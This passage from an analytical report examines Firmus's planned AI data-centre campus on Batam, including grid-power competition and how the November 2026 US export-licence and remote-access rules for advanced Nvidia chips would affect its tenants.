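The plan is still more likely to be separate from the Firmus project. BP Batam welcomed the Firmus campus in June and hosted the signing of DayOne's power contract, so it would probably have recognised a plan to finance the same project. Blackstone could also build on Batam through AirTrunk, the data centre operator whose purchase it led in 2024. But a programme this large could include several projects, and the report doesn't rule out Firmus as one of them.

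If the plan is separate, it would compete with Firmus for electricity. With cooling, 440 MW of computers would need roughly 550 MW from the grid. DayOne and two other data centre companies have already asked for about 800 MW. Together, that is 1,350 MW, nearly one and a half times what PLN Batam could supply in October. Firmus would have the advantage of DayOne's signed contract, but only if it fills the halls before PLN Batam comes under pressure to give unused power to someone else.

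In September, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said Nvidia planned to invest US$4.5 billion in Batam's special economic zone, according to Noveliana (2026), in *Benarkah NVIDIA Akan Investasi di Batam?*. He may have meant a different project, since Kabil is outside the Nongsa zone. He may also have been counting chips that other companies would buy from Nvidia, in which case the figure could include part of Firmus's order. The figure is far higher than the hundreds of millions that Nvidia was reportedly discussing with Firmus a month later.

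The authorities are reconsidering how many data centres Batam can support. In August, Fadli (2026) counted at least 16 new ones at various stages in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*. On 8 December, CNA reported in *Batam drawing up roadmap to manage data centre growth* (2026) that officials were assessing the island's water and electricity capacity. A limit on new projects would help Firmus by keeping competitors off the grid, but if it also applied to projects already under construction, Firmus could have chips on order and too little power to run them.

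## US export rules and who may rent the chips

Since 19 November 2026, anyone shipping Nvidia's advanced chips to Indonesia has needed a US licence, unless the company receiving them is American. Firmus is Australian, so shipments to it need a licence. The same rule limits how much computing power Firmus could rent to Chinese companies without a further licence.

### The licence for Indonesia

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be routes for diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them directly. The requirement depends on the chips' destination, so Firmus could not avoid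 it by renting only to start-ups from friendly countries.

US law applies to Nvidia's chips even though its main chip supplier is in Taiwan. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That rule extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

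Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the seller reports the sale. Oracle should therefore be able to add chips at Nongsa without a licence, while Firmus needs one at Kabil, on the same island. Firmus has large American shareholders, but none is known to be its parent. If Firmus dropped out, DayOne would have a new reason to prefer an American hyperscaler as the replacement.

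Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "end users" as well as American recipients. If Meta rented a whole hall on Batam, Firmus could argue that Meta was the end user. The argument might fail, because Firmus would own and run the machines and Meta would only use them remotely. The argument would be even harder to make if start-ups from several countries shared the hall.

Firmus did not need a US export licence for Indonesia when it announced the campus in June 2026. The Biden administration had issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that an older licence requirement remained in force for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other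 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated that requirement in guidance dated 31 May, four weeks before the announcement.

The new licence could delay the opening. It is not known whether anyone has applied, but if Nvidia did so on 19 November and the bureau took three months, it would decide in mid-February, about six weeks before the end of the quarter in which Firmus wants to start. Firmus also owed up to US$550 million in prepayments by December, so it may have had to pay for chips before it knew whether it could import them. Lenders would probably want to see the licence before lending.

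The rule also covers Malaysia, as The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reported, and Singapore. Firmus therefore faces the same requirement for new chips at the two Malaysian sites it has promised to OpenAI, unless OpenAI counts as the end user.

### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

Until November, US controls restricted the sale of chips much more tightly than their use. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country.

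The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the site will give certain companies access to significant computing power. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. The bureau treats Hong Kong as part of China.

The restriction applies to data centres anywhere, including Batam. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it too narrowly, as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by choosing not to ask.

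The bureau sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A Rubin GPU can do up to 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 140,000. The table applies the formula to the peak speeds Nvidia advertises.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to reach the threshold |
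|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| GB300, as in Melbourne | About 60,000 | 200 |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | 86 |

One Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs comes to about 10.1 million, just under the threshold, and two racks would be well over it. Eighty-six GPUs are less than 0.1 per cent of the Batam campus, even if it holds only 114,000. As chips improve, fewer of them will fit under the limit unless the bureau raises it.

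The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the total. It refers in some places to power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Firmus could rent one Vera Rubin rack to each of ten Chinese start-ups if the limit applies to each customer, but only one rack in total if it applies to all Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for the data centre, so the stricter reading is safer.

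### Earlier rentals in Jakarta and Malaysia

Chinese companies had already used Nvidia chips in both countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought. That cluster would be roughly seven times the new threshold.

In June 2025 the same newspaper described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the drives' data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Carrying the data by hand avoided a slow and conspicuous transfer over the internet.

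The bureau's earlier position suggests that renting the chips was legal in itself, though a deal could still have broken other export rules. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule also contains "contestable" statements about the legality of past deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators in the region may therefore have to defend deals they thought were lawful when they signed them.

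### What Firmus would have to know about its tenants

Firmus, DayOne and Nvidia are not known to have explained how they will comply with the rule at Batam, and the rule does not mention the campus. The analysis below is an inference from the rule's general terms.

Firmus would first have to find out where each customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, on the May guidance, similarly advised chip exporters to identify a buyer's parent before shipping. The November rule extends these checks to data centres and calls for a check on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries.

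Ownership and headquarters are separate tests. A Singapore start-up that is 15 per cent owned by a Chinese investor would not normally have a Chinese parent, so it would not need a licence on that ground alone. Firmus would still have to check the investor's rights, because a small shareholder can sometimes control a company. Start-ups also raise money often, so one that passed the check in 2027 might have a different owner by 2029.

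Customers who resell access are a harder problem, because the rule covers indirect as well as direct access. Firmus wants to rent to companies that run AI models for other businesses, and it would need those companies to check their own customers and report what they found. The table shows how the rule would probably apply to different tenants.

| Tenant | Would the limit on Chinese customers apply? | What Firmus would need to check |
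|---|---|---|
| An American start-up running its own product | No | Its parent company, and whether it resells capacity |
| The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, renting one Vera Rubin rack | Not by itself, but the rack probably counts towards the total | Other Chinese customers at the site and at linked sites |
| The same subsidiary, renting 1,000 Rubin GPUs | Yes | Whether the bureau has granted a licence |
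| A Chinese retailer using the chips only to recommend products | No | That it does not use them for anything else |
| An American company selling AI services to Chinese businesses | Possibly | How much computing power those businesses receive |

The fourth row reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption would be difficult to police, because the same GPUs can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Firmus would probably need contract terms that let it monitor how customers use the chips.

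The bureau reviews applications case by case, so a tenant with a Chinese parent could still be approved. But the tenant would have to wait for approval it might not get, which makes it hard to sign a take-or-pay contract. Firmus's simplest course would be to turn such customers away. It may lose little business at first, as its two named customers, Meta and OpenAI, are American. The loss would matter more if Firmus struggled to fill the campus.

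Firmus's other sites could also affect the count. The bureau adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as a single system. If Firmus ran Batam and its Malaysian sites that way, a Chinese customer with one Vera Rubin rack in each country would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the capacity for such customers separate.

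DayOne's past ownership by the Chinese company GDS probably does not bring the campus under the limit. DayOne is based in Singapore and will not rent out computing power at Batam, and a minority stake would not normally make GDS its ultimate parent. The stake could still come up in the bureau's review of the licence for Indonesia, because officials worried about diversion would want to know who had physical access to the chips.

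DayOne could also have duties. If a data centre later starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, the rule requires its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence. Firmus is the more natural applicant because it will own and run the chips, but DayOne would be wise to settle in the lease who would apply.

### Chips already installed

Operators that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut off a neocloud's supply of new chips. The May guidance was more lenient and let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had.

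No chips are known to be running at Firmus's Batam campus, so the deadline should not affect it directly. It could still affect the campus indirectly. If Chinese companies gave up capacity in Malaysia and Singapore in February, those chips would come onto the market just before Firmus hoped to open, and local chip rents could fall. But the licence requirement will slow the arrival of new chips in the region, which would push rents up.

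Chips that Firmus installs later would stay under the rule for as long as they were in use. If Firmus opened a hall with only American tenants and re-let it to a Chinese company in 2031, it would need a new licence. Firmus would therefore have fewer possible customers for its old chips once its first contracts end.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) argues that remote access should not let companies get around limits on shipments. (The US government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The argument is strong because a GPU in Jakarta does the same work for a Shanghai company as one in Shanghai. The bureau fears that China could use models built through remote access for weapons and cyber-espionage.

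The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows chips like Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China itself, subject to case-by-case approval. Chip sellers can argue that this makes US policy inconsistent. The two policies can be reconciled, because the H200 is much slower than the chips planned for Batam, and Washington can allow China some older chips while keeping it away from the newest. A stronger objection is that an operator can cut off a remote customer at any time, whereas nobody can switch off a chip that has already gone to China.

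For host countries, the main objections are cost and lost investment. In August, Wang's *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (2026) warned that cloud companies and data centre operators in South-East Asia could face more compliance work. After the rule came out, CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported analysts' warnings of harm to investment and operations in Indonesia. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and ownership checks over many sites, but Firmus plans to serve many small customers, so its cost per contract would be higher.

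Indonesia also has to worry about what its companies do, because the bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip controls. Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response to the new controls, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States was ready to cooperate on secure exports. An agreement could make licences for Batam easier to get, but neither report shows that Firmus's chips would qualify.

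The rule may still change, as the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

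Political pressure makes a much looser rule unlikely. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the current rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned within two weeks. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau issued the rule amid predictions that Congress would closely oversee how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China. If Congress wrote stricter controls into law, a later administration would find them harder to relax, which matters to Firmus because its partnership with Nvidia runs until 2034.
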